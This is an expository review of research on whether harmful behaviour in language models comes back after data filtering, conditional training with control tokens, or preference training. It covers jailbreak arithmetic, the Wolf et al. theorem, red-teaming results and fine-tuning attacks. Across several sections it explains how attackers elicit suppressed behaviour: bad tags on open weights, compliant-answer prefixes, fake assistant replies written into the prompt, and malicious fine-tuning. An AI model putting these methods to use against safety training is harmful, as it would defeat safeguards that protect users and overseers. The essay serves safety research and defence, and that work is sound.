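# How easily harmful behaviour returns after data filtering, conditional training and preference training

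## The three approaches and the charge against conditional training

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting those weights in response to the model's mistakes.

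Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens, most of them from the web, and its weights shift to make each next token in that text more probable. Post-training then makes the model usable, typically as an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. Post-training is a small part of training. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Steerable by Design* that today's work on alignment and control takes place in roughly the final 1% of training tokens. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, whoever does it.

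Web text contains a good deal that nobody wants from an assistant, such as abusive forum posts. A language model writes by predicting text, so a model that learns to predict abusive posts also learns to write them. A developer who wants a civil model can intervene before, during or after pretraining.

Data filtering removes harmful text before the model trains on it. A classifier, often a small model that scores text for toxicity, rates the posts, and the developer discards those that score too badly. Some developers block whole websites known for abuse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens instead of whole documents. In each case, the model still trains on any harmful text the filter misses.

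Conditional training keeps all the posts and labels them. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a version in which a classifier scores every sentence. Sentences that reach a threshold get a "good" tag in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" one. These tags, or control tokens, are special symbols added to the vocabulary. Pretraining then runs as usual on the tagged text, so the model learns what sort of sentence follows each tag. When the model is in use, the developer's software supplies the good tag. Castillo and colleagues trace the idea back through CTRL, a 2019 model whose control codes came from sources such as web addresses and the names of Reddit forums. In a newer version, Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, tag only the hazardous sentences and then train the model to refuse hazardous questions whenever the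 tag is missing, so that the untagged state is the safe one.

Preference training leaves the pretraining data unchanged. The model learns from both civil and abusive posts, without labels, and post-training then rewards some answers over others, such as a patient reply to an angry user over an insulting one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In practice, developers can combine either method with some filtering.

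### The charge and the reply

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) make the charge against conditional training in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. In a paragraph on earlier methods, they grant that control tokens guide a model's output effectively, but object that these methods teach the model to generate high-risk text during training and suppress it only later. They argue that this leaves the model open to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a safety-trained model do what it was trained to refuse, without any change to its weights. They think the danger is greatest when the weights are public, because attackers can then "reverse-engineer or manipulate control signals". Korbak and colleagues' method is one of the two examples they cite.

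This is an inference from how conditional training works. Wang and colleagues did not try to jailbreak a conditionally trained model, and they leave the jailbreak resistance of their own method to future work. Their method lets the model read abusive text but does not reward it for predicting that text, in the hope that it learns to recognise abuse without learning to write it. They also think filtering leaves a model poorly equipped to recognise or answer abuse from users, and they call RLHF "brittle".

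Their wording fits preference training better than it fits conditional training, its intended target. A preference-trained model learns first and is corrected later. Korbak and colleagues make almost the same complaint about the standard recipe, which they describe as "learning and then unlearning undesirable behavior". In conditional training, the two kinds of text carry different labels from the start, and the only "suppression" is that the developer asks for one kind and not the other. However, only conditional training uses a tag, a single known symbol that the developer has deliberately tied to the abusive text.

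Korbak and colleagues argue for keeping abusive text in the training data because it carries useful information. A thread full of insults may also hold the only good explanation of why a particular engine stalls. Citing earlier work on detoxifying models, they write that removing all undesirable content "severely handicaps" a model's capabilities, and that good text is already in short supply. A developer who discards much of a collection must train on less text or repeat what remains. They add that narrower data can make a model less robust and amplify social biases. They also doubt that a model can be reliably corrected after pretraining, since large models are quite resistant to forgetting what they trained on. They conclude that human preferences should enter during pretraining and that the text which violates them should stay in the data.

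Lee and colleagues make a stronger argument for fields such as virology, where dangerous and benign knowledge share a vocabulary. They argue that a model can refuse precisely only if it knows the answers it has to refuse to give.

Wang and Korbak both want the bad text in the training data, and both expect something to go wrong in a model that has never trained on any. They disagree about whether the model should be trained to produce it. There is no reason to expect the downsides of filtering to be equally large for every kind of content. Abusiveness is a propensity, a tendency to act in some way, while the steps of a laboratory procedure are knowledge, precise information that a model either has or lacks. Rathi and Radford point out that a model trained without toxic posts has still seen the same words in harmless settings, whereas a model trained without a subject like medicine later encounters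 kinds of tokens it never trained on.

### Who writes the text before the user's words

How much the charge matters depends on who controls the tag. When someone types a question into a chat service, the application adds its own instructions, markers showing whose turn it is and, for a conditionally trained model, the tag. Under closed access, the developer or a hosting company runs the model on its own servers and writes this surrounding text, so users supply only their own messages. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, and its user controls the whole input, including the tag.

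With closed access, a provider can prevent users from entering a tag even if they know its name. *Control Tokens*, a page of Mistral AI's documentation, describes one way to do this. The company's early chat format marked the user's turn with ordinary strings, so a user could type the same strings into a message and break the format. Later versions use control tokens that exist only as numbers in the vocabulary, so users cannot type them. Lee and colleagues rely on a similar method. If the provider leaves their tag out of the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, a user who types the tag's name produces five ordinary tokens instead. They state that their threat model excludes attackers who have the weights.

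Releasing a model's weights removes this protection and several others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any separate filter on inputs and outputs, retrain the model as they like and pass on copies that nobody can monitor. The developer also can't withdraw a flawed model once it is released. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with millions of downloads a month.

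Some arrangements fall in between. For example, a company may let customers fine-tune a closed model through its servers, so they change the weights without receiving a copy of them.

### Three readings of "one token away"

The worry about conditional training is that the harmful behaviour is one token away. People can mean quite different things by this, and each meaning requires a different attacker.

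Read literally, the charge means that a user puts the bad tag in front of the text and the model turns abusive. The attacker needs no skill, but does need control over where the tag goes. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, but a customer of a closed service has it only if the provider has been careless. On this reading, the charge applies only to conditional training, because data filtering and preference training give the attacker no tag to type.

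On a looser reading, the tag is unnecessary and a short, ordinary prompt has the same effect. Castillo and colleagues describe how this might happen. A model trained on unlabelled text from Wikipedia and Reddit has to infer the source from the preceding text in order to predict the next word, and a few Reddit-like sentences may be enough to put it into what they call "Reddit mode". In the forum example, a few lines of a hostile thread would have the same effect. An attacker would only need to be able to enter a prompt, and the vulnerability, if it is real, also threatens a preference-trained model.

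Castillo and colleagues reach a conclusion that favours labels. If the model receives the source as a separate input, it no longer has to infer the source from the context, so whoever writes the context loses some influence. They present this as a simplification. Their own system predicts its next labels from the text as it writes. They concede that an attacker might shift those predictions by manipulating the text, but they expect this to require access to the model's internals.

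On the loosest reading, "one token" means "easily", and the claim is that a little fine-tuning brings the behaviour back. Doing this on purpose is called a fine-tuning attack. It can also happen by accident, because benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, sometimes weakens safeguards too. None of the three approaches fully prevents this. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. A filtered model can learn abuse from new examples, just as another model learned it from its original training data. The hope behind filtering is that teaching a behaviour from scratch takes much more work than reviving one, but this has to be tested by experiment.

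Evidence for one of these readings does little to support or undermine the others. A provider may completely block access to the tag, yet a well-chosen ten-line prompt may still bring the harmful behaviour back. A model that resists every known prompt may also return to that behaviour after a few hours of retraining.

### Elicitation cost

The natural way to compare such different attacks is by how much it takes to get a behaviour out of a model, counted in prompt tokens, fine-tuning examples or steps, data or money. This measure makes sense because, as Casper and colleagues suggest, if no safeguard survives unlimited fine-tuning, a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". How much an attacker would need to bring out the bad behaviour then matters more than whether it is still "in" the model.

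Nobody knows how to convert between fifty tokens of prompt and fifty training examples, so comparisons are safest between models of similar size under the same kind of attack. Prompt length can also be a misleading measure of effort, because a twenty-word jailbreak may take a specialist weeks to find but no effort to reuse once someone posts it online. The bad tag is an extreme case. It is one token long, and anyone who has read the model's documentation already knows it, but it is useless to someone who cannot put it in the model's input.

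Researchers more often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack. This rate depends heavily on the attack. In normal use, with no attack, a filtered model, a conditionally trained model running behind its good tag and a well-made preference-trained model might all refuse or deflect nearly every harmful request and so score close to zero. That score cannot distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but isn't using it, and the charge against conditional training is about this difference.

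Even a low rate of harmful behaviour under attack can be more reassuring than it should be. If a jailbreak works on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

With open weights, the attacker can also choose the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls for worst-case assessments of such models to cover the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning, but adds that it remains unclear how to estimate this rigorously. Any measurement of the effort needed to elicit harmful behaviour is therefore an upper bound, because it reflects the easiest attack tried so far and an easier one may exist.

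## What each training method leaves in the model, in theory

Training adjusts a model's weights to maximise a number called the objective, and each approach has its own. We can use each objective to work out how a perfectly trained model would treat harmful text, and so how much an attacker would have to add to make the model produce it. Real training only comes near the optimum, and the objective doesn't determine how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on. The results are therefore a better guide to which quantities matter than to their exact size.

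### The objectives

Ordinary pretraining maximises likelihood. Let x be a document made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and let π(x) be the probability that the model assigns to it. The objective, added up over all documents, is

log π(x) = Σⱼ log π(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σⱼ adds up the terms for every position j. The best-fitting model reproduces the proportions of its data, so if 1% of the sentences in the data are toxic, about 1% of the sentences it writes without a prompt will be toxic.

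Filtering and conditional training both need a score for the text. Korbak and colleagues write R for a reward function, such as the negative of a classifier's estimate that a sentence is toxic, and t for a threshold. Their filtering objective for a document is

log π(x) if the average of R over its sentences is above t, and 0 otherwise

A document discarded by data filtering has no effect on the model's weights, so it does not train the model to write toxic text or to avoid it. Such text ends up with a low probability only because probabilities must sum to one and training raises the probability of the documents that remain.

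Since this filter averages over a whole document, a long, civil thread with one vicious insult may pass. The model may also generalise, learning what an insult is from novels, dictionaries and court reports and then writing its own.

Wang and colleagues apply the same weight of zero to individual toxic tokens and leave them in the context. In a second version, they replace the zero with log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the toxic token. Unlike the zero weight, this term penalises the model for predicting the token, because it falls as p rises.

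For conditional training, let s₁, s₂ and so on be the sentences of the document and c₁, c₂ and so on their tags, with t as the threshold between good and bad. The objective is

log π(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …)

Conditional training maximises ordinary likelihood on text with a tag added. Toxic sentences count as much as any others, so training rewards the model for making them probable after the bad tag. Wang and colleagues are right that the method is designed to fit the distribution of bad text.

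The tags are part of the text, so the model also learns to predict them. After a run of abusive sentences, the most likely next tag is the bad one, and without intervention the model would generate that tag and then more abusive text. Korbak and colleagues prevent this by setting the bad tag's probability to zero during generation. They also leave the tags off a random 1% of sentences so that the model is trained on some untagged text.

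Preference training starts from a finished model, π₀. Let x now be a prompt, y an answer and r(x, y) the reward for that answer. Training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

The average runs over answers that the model itself writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best possible model would give the single highest-scoring text every time. With it, the best possible model is

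π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers sum to one. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, with π₀ as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. The formula does not depend on where the reward comes from, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to both human preferences and automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

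The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so the optimally trained model can still give any answer that the original model could, only less often. Korbak, Perez and Buckley contrast this with a hard rule, such as never writing a curse word, which multiplies a text's original probability by zero if the text breaks the rule and by one if it doesn't. In theory, this gives a curse a probability of exactly zero, but a real network can only approximate that target.

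For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO maximises

log σ( β · log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β · log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. Only the difference between the two counts, so the objective can improve while both answers become rarer, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, saw this in small models trained on artificial data, where DPO also lowered the probability of the text it was meant to favour.

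### What the bad tag calls up depends on the threshold

If conditional training fits the bad distribution, the developer's choice of threshold determines what that distribution contains. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a collection are toxic, and a classifier ranks every toxic sentence as less safe than every harmless one. If the developer gives the bad tag only to the toxic sentences, that tag will yield toxic text about 100% of the time. A more cautious developer might give the good tag to the safest 5% of sentences and the bad tag to the other 95%. The bad tag would then cover 94 harmless sentences for every toxic one, so it would yield toxic text 1/95 of the time, or about 1.05%. That is hardly more than the 1% that a model trained without tags would produce.

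| Share of all sentences tagged bad | Toxic share of what follows the bad tag |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 1.05% |

The criticism that one token calls up the behaviour is therefore true of some conditionally trained models but means little for others. Korbak and colleagues chose a strict standard for "good", close to the one in the last row.

A strict standard also has a drawback, because the model learns nearly everything from sentences marked bad and must apply that knowledge under the good tag, which appeared on only one sentence in twenty. The toxic text is also still in the training data. An attacker who uses the bad tag from the last row and adds a line of abuse is in much the same position as someone prompting an ordinary pretrained model.

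### Preference training lowers the odds

The optimum for preference training is easiest to use as odds. Suppose that every answer to a prompt is either harmful or harmless, and that answers of the same kind earn the same reward. Dividing the formula for harmful answers by the formula for harmless ones cancels Z(x). The new odds of a harmful answer are then the old odds multiplied by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is how much more reward a harmless answer earns.

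Suppose the original model gives the harmful answer with probability 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, and suppose the gap is 5 and β is 1. Training then divides the odds by exp(5), or about 148. The odds fall to about 1 to 594, a probability of 0.17%, so the model looks safe in ordinary use.

Now suppose an attacker finds a prefix, such as the opening words of a compliant answer, after which the original model would continue harmfully with a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Training still divides these odds by 148, which leaves about 0.67 to 1, or a probability of 40%. The prefix multiplies the odds by 396, which more than offsets the reduction from training.

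This calculation assumes that the reward gap is still 5 after the prefix, but it may not be. A reward model may give a low score to an answer that begins by agreeing and then breaks off to refuse. Refusing then scores little higher than complying, so the gap shrinks towards zero and the probability of a harmful answer rises towards 99%. A developer can also widen the gap by rewarding the model for recovering from a bad start. A gap of 10 lowers the probability to about 0.45%, and a gap of about 11 restores the original 0.17%. Halving β has the same effect as doubling the gap, but it also lets the model drift further from π₀ in every other respect.

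The assumption also fails if training never included anything like the prefix. The formula describes the best answer to each prompt separately, but a model uses one set of weights for all prompts, including those for which training never computed a reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training at a given distance from π₀, and that how much reward a model collects does not determine how it generalises. The 40% follows from the formula under one assumption, and the figure for a real model could be well above or below it.

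### Ordinary prompts as evidence for a mode

A prefix can move the original model from 0.2 to 0.99. A common explanation generalises the "Reddit mode" of Castillo and colleagues. It treats the model as a mixture of modes, such as a hostile one and a civil one, whose weights shift with the text so far. *Blink of an eye* (2025) applies the same idea to jailbreaks, describing a model as jailbroken when its unaligned component gives the text so far a much higher probability than its aligned component does.

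By Bayes' rule, the odds of the hostile mode after a token are the odds before it times the token's likelihood ratio, which is the token's probability under the hostile mode divided by its probability under the civil one. If the odds start at 1 to 99 and every token of the prompt is three times as probable under the hostile mode, the odds after four tokens are 81 to 99, and the civil mode is still slightly more likely. After five tokens the odds are 243 to 99, and the hostile mode has a probability of 71%.

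A tag can do this in one token if it is diagnostic enough. If the developer tags only toxic sentences as bad, the bad tag never precedes a civil sentence, so its likelihood ratio has no upper limit. If the developer tags 2% of sentences as bad, the ratio is 99, which is enough to bring odds of 1 to 99 to even. At 10%, the ratio is 11. At 95%, it is 1.05, which makes the tag far weaker evidence than a single ordinary token from the example, with its ratio of 3.

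In the same calculation, preference training changes the starting odds. If it divides the odds by 148, as in the previous example, they fall from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 14,700, and the attacker needs nine tokens instead of five. Because evidence multiplies the odds, a large cut in how often a model misbehaves can add only a few tokens to the prompt that undoes it.

Filtering and the good tag also give the same result here. Suppose the classifier misses one toxic sentence in ten and never flags a harmless one. A filtered model then trains on one toxic sentence for every 990 harmless ones, and a conditionally trained model sees the same proportion behind its good tag. In both models, seven hostile tokens are enough to make hostile text the more likely continuation. The models may still differ in how well they can produce that text. The filtered model has learned from only a tenth of the toxic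 text, whereas the conditionally trained model has learned from all of it, mostly under the other tag. Its training objective does not determine how much of that skill is available after the good tag.

Some experiments suggest that real models behave roughly like this. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, up to 128 answers in the style of a psychopathic, narcissistic or otherwise unwelcome persona, then asked whether it agreed with various statements. As the number of answers increased, agreement with the persona rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, which is the curve that Bayes' rule predicts for accumulating evidence. Pushing the model's internal activations towards or away from the persona moved the whole curve left or right, as a change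 in the starting odds would. Their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results that they had not used to fit it.

Arora and colleagues used a similar formula to study what post-training changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour still returned in full when the prompt contained enough examples. They conclude that such training mostly alters how readily the model enters a mode and leaves intact its ability to operate in that mode. In their experiments on artificial data, however, heavier fine-tuning on one kind of text did erode the model's knowledge of the other kinds, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before their starting probabilities shifted. They suggest that developers may be using too little computing power on post-training, compared with pretraining, to erode that knowledge.

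### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this line of thought into a theorem. They assume that every sentence has a true score for a given behaviour, say politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then write the model as

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a text when it has no prompt. P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component at the start. The theorem needs the following to be true:

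- The weight α is above zero, however small.
- P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
- The components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, the logarithm of each new sentence's likelihood ratio averages more than some fixed d, no matter how much text came before. (Wolf and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the β of preference training.)

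If so, then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/d) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof follows the arithmetic of the five tokens. After a prompt s, the weight of the bad component is no longer α but

1 / (1 + [(1 − α)/α] · [P₊(s)/P₋(s)])

An attacker can draw the prompt from P₋, so that each sentence adds at least d, on average, to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). Once that ratio is much larger than (1 − α)/α, the bad component has nearly all the weight and the whole model behaves like P₋.

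The prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad component rarer gives little protection. With d at 5, making it a thousand times rarer adds about 1.4 sentences to the prompt. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues put log 1/α between 18 and 30 and d between 5 and 20. Even a log 1/α of 18 corresponds to a weight of about one in 66 million. With ε at 0.1, the formula still gives prompts of only one to seven sentences across these ranges.

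Further theorems cover common defences, with somewhat stronger assumptions for the first two described here. Placing a fixed instruction before the user's text increases the length an attacker needs in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, every civil reply from the model counts as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/d sentences to the required length, which is less than one sentence for a hundred answers and a d of 5.

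To test the mechanism, researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a preference-trained model, to be disagreeable, and used the copy as a stand-in for P₋. Text sampled from the copy turned the original model disagreeable within a few sentences. This was close to their estimate of three, which they based on how fast the two models' predictions converged. A default instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

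Wolf and colleagues ran the same experiment on the pretrained version, before any preference training, and their estimate of d was five times smaller. They conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. In the formula, a fivefold rise in d would at least cancel out a fall in α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion. If the conjecture holds, conditional training could have the same problem, since its tags train the model to keep the two kinds of text apart.

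### Objections to the mixture view

The equation for P requires almost no assumptions by itself because, as Wolf and colleagues point out, anyone can split a distribution over text into a better and a worse part, for example by the source of the training documents. The theorem's substantive assumptions are its other conditions, which are demanding. For example, a component that writes vile forum posts but civil business letters does not qualify as P₋, which must behave badly after every prompt.

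The assumption that d is fixed is also doubtful. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence in a prompt has diminishing returns, which they fit as N raised to a power below one, where N is the number of examples. If the evidence in the five-token example grew with the square root of the number of tokens (an arbitrary choice), the attacker would need 18 tokens instead of five, and about 77 instead of nine after preference training. Wolf and colleagues extend their result to a d that shrinks with prompt length, but the required length then grows faster than the logarithm of 1/α.

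A model trained on conversations has a different weakness. Good transcripts show the assistant replying patiently to rude users, so rudeness from the user is quite probable under the civil mode too, and its likelihood ratio may be close to one. The assistant's own earlier replies are better evidence of which mode it is in. This fits the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, whose prompts contained the assistant's own answers in the unwanted style. It also suggests that an attacker gains more from writing fake assistant replies into the prompt than from being abusive.

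*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) challenges the Bayesian reading most directly. It tests a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information, as with patients in a drug trial. A model that has seen the results of 50 patients could predict the next result immediately, or it could first invent results for some further patients. Its prediction should be the same on average either way, because the invented results add no information. In tests on simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke this rule in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short stretches of invented data but drifted over longer ones.

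Falck and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is false. Their result rules out exact Bayesian updating, so the length of a successful attack can't be calculated directly from a formula. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that hostile text in the prompt makes hostile continuations more likely, since a model can combine evidence badly and still respond to it. Arora and colleagues found that non-Bayesian formulas fitted their data equally well, so they call the Bayesian account compatible with how models behave but do not claim to have proved it.

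The theorem also does little to establish whether a suitable P₋ exists, which matters most for filtering. It requires a component that misbehaves reliably, which is a stronger condition than the trivial sense in which α is never zero because language models give every string of tokens some probability. A filtered model may well have such a component for abuse, learned from posts the filter missed and harmless descriptions of quarrels. For a laboratory procedure, the component would have to contain knowledge of the procedure. A prompt can shift weight towards knowledge already in the model, but it cannot supply missing steps unless the attacker already knows them and writes them in.

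## Pretraining experiments with labelled harmful text

In theory, using a good tag leaves a model about as likely to write hostile text as filtering does, and how dangerous the bad tag is depends only on the developer's threshold. Most later work on labelled pretraining builds on experiments by Korbak and colleagues, who trained small models from scratch. Each model had 124 million weights and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text.

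The experiments covered three kinds of unwanted text, each with an automatic scorer. A classifier estimated the probability that a text was toxic. A detector counted items of personal data, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, per character. A checker counted violations of Python's style guide per character of Python code. Lower scores are better on all three.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares ordinary pretraining with five other methods: conditional training, filtering, unlikelihood training and two methods from reinforcement learning that give more weight to text the scorer rates as better. Unlikelihood training applies the log(1 − p) penalty to every token of a sentence that scores too badly. Wang and colleagues later applied the same penalty to single tokens.

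### Behaviour behind the good tag

To measure everyday behaviour, the researchers had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt, or with only the good tag in the case of conditional training. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. Filtering came first or second among the five methods on every task, and it beat conditional training on code. The toxicity filter kept only the best-scoring quarter of the documents, and the model trained on that quarter about four times. The two weighting methods improved only slightly on ordinary pretraining.

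The argument for keeping bad text in the data is that models need it to become capable, and the results on this are mixed. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity models averaged 72.1 points with ordinary pretraining, 71.4 with conditional training and 71.0 with filtering. Those gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Unlikelihood training scored 68.8. As a rough gauge of general ability, Korbak and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a far larger model. By that measure, filtering did worst on personal data and code. But when the code models had 100 attempts at each problem in a programming test, filtering was the only one of the five methods that matched ordinary pretraining. Filtering therefore did some damage, though hardly severe damage, and models this small have few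 abilities to lose.

### Red-teaming with the tag out of reach

To simulate an attacker, the researchers had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, write prompts over ten rounds. They started from a pool of existing prompts. In each round, software drew four examples from the pool, favouring prompts whose answers had the worst average scores so far, and InstructGPT wrote 20 similar prompts. The target model answered each prompt 512 times. A full search produced 200 new prompts and about 100,000 answers, and the researchers ran ten searches for each model and task.

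Averaged over all the prompts in the pool, conditional training and filtering were the most robust overall. On toxicity and personal data, conditional training scored up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining even after the tenth round. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. Every method's scores were still getting worse when the search stopped, so a longer search would probably have found better attacks.

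An attacker needs only one prompt that works, however, and the best prompts give a less reassuring picture than the averages:

| Score after the best prompt found | Ordinary pretraining | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Unlikelihood training did even better on toxicity, scoring 0.008. On personal data, the conditionally trained model did worse than the ordinary one. The prompts that defeated it were lists of placeholder email addresses. A score of 0.058 means about one detected item every 17 characters, so the model was probably just continuing the list. The code scores are harder to interpret because they include the attacker's code as well as the model's answer.

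The toxicity scores also allow a rough test of the idea that a good tag only changes the starting odds. The most effective prompt raised the ordinary model's score from 0.0141 to 0.96, which multiplies the odds by nearly 1,700. The same multiplication would raise the conditionally trained model's score from 0.0011 to about 0.65, but the most effective prompt found for it reached only 0.16. This suggests that the good tag protected the model somewhat better than this idea predicts. The evidence is weak because the two models faced different prompts and an average classifier score is only a stand-in for the probability of a hostile mode.

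The attacker in these tests, like a customer of a closed service, never controlled the tag. Software put the good tag before the attacker's prompt and set the bad tag's probability to zero while the model answered. The attacker's text therefore came between the good tag and the answer. A chat application could make the task easier for the model by inserting a new good tag just before each reply.

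### What the models write after the bad tag

The red-teaming therefore tested whether ordinary prompts can bring back the behaviour, not whether the bad tag itself does. When the researchers presented the work online, they told a reader that they had also run the models with the bad tag, and that the models tend to write toxic text after it. They added that they had given the good tag to only about the safest 5% of sentences and the bad tag to the other 95%, so the text after a bad tag is not always bad. Other readers proposed deleting the bad tag before releasing a model's weights.

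The two parts of the reply are hard to reconcile. By the earlier calculation, with a threshold this strict, a perfectly fitted model should be barely more toxic after the bad tag than a model trained without tags. Real models may react to the tag more strongly than a perfectly fitted model would, or the researchers may have been describing a few striking samples. They gave no rate, so we can't tell.

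The 95% also seems to apply only to toxicity. For personal data and code, Korbak and colleagues set the threshold at zero, so a sentence or line got the bad tag only if the detector found something wrong with it. In those models the bad tag is strong evidence of what comes next, and the literal charge should hold. This is less alarming because the "bad" text is a sentence with someone's name in it or a badly formatted line of code. The tag would be much more dangerous if a developer used it the same way for abuse, tagging only text in which the detector found some.

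### A warning tag and a decoder that avoids it

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a tag mainly to detect harmful text. The researchers trained models mostly on educational web pages, mathematics and code. The models had 1.7 billion weights, about 14 times as many as those in the earlier experiments. Classifiers rated how unsafe the web text was, from 0 (safe) to 5. The researchers then inserted a warning tag at random positions in the unsafe passages only, amounting to 5% of each passage's length.

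The model learns to predict this tag along with the rest of the text. A well-trained model should give the tag a probability of about 5% at each point in a text that it recognises as unsafe, and close to zero elsewhere. The tag's probability can therefore be used to estimate, at each point, whether the text has turned harmful.

Their decoding method, SafeBeam, uses this estimate to modify beam search, which ordinarily extends several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones. For each candidate, SafeBeam computes how likely the warning tag is to come next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest values, then chooses the most probable of the rest. Because the rule has no fixed standard of safety, half of the candidates pass the filter even if all of them are harmful.

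The researchers also rewrote much of the unsafe text. A language model turned moderately unsafe pages into explanations with added context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and these dialogues were then turned into short moral lessons.

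The tests used plainly worded harmful requests, or the openings of harmful texts for models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Stage of training | Ordinary pretraining | Rewritten data | Rewritten data with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths problems | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

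All the models look safe after safety tuning, which taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After benign fine-tuning on school-level maths problems (last row), the ordinary model fulfilled more than a third of the harmful requests, up from almost none, although nothing in the maths data concerned safety. Testing that stopped after safety tuning would have missed nearly all of the difference between the models.

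The headline comparisons, 44% against 11% before tuning and 38.8% against about 8% at the end, both depend on SafeBeam. Without it, the final figure is 23.0%. The rewritten data accounts for 15.8 percentage points of the total 30.5-point improvement, and the combination of tag and decoder accounts for the other 14.7. A separate comparison also gives 23.0% as the result for rewritten data before any tagging, so the model tested without SafeBeam probably had no tag either. If so, the table doesn't show how a tagged model would behave under ordinary sampling.

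A company that runs the model can apply SafeBeam to every answer. Someone who downloads the weights and uses standard software runs the model without SafeBeam, so they don't need an attack to remove its protection.

Maini and colleagues did not put the warning tag in the prompt. The tag occurs only in unsafe text, so it should be good evidence that more will follow, and under ordinary sampling it could act much like a bad tag. Their fine-tuning test is also mild, because it measures whether harmful behaviour returns by accident. Later researchers have attacked these models with harmful data.

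### Models trained only on the safest text

One result in the same study counts against filtering. After the maths fine-tuning, a model trained on only the safest text, rated 0, fulfilled 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on the raw data. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe pages to the safe data lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%. With moral lessons as well, it fell to 20.0% according to the study's text, or 23.0% according to its chart.

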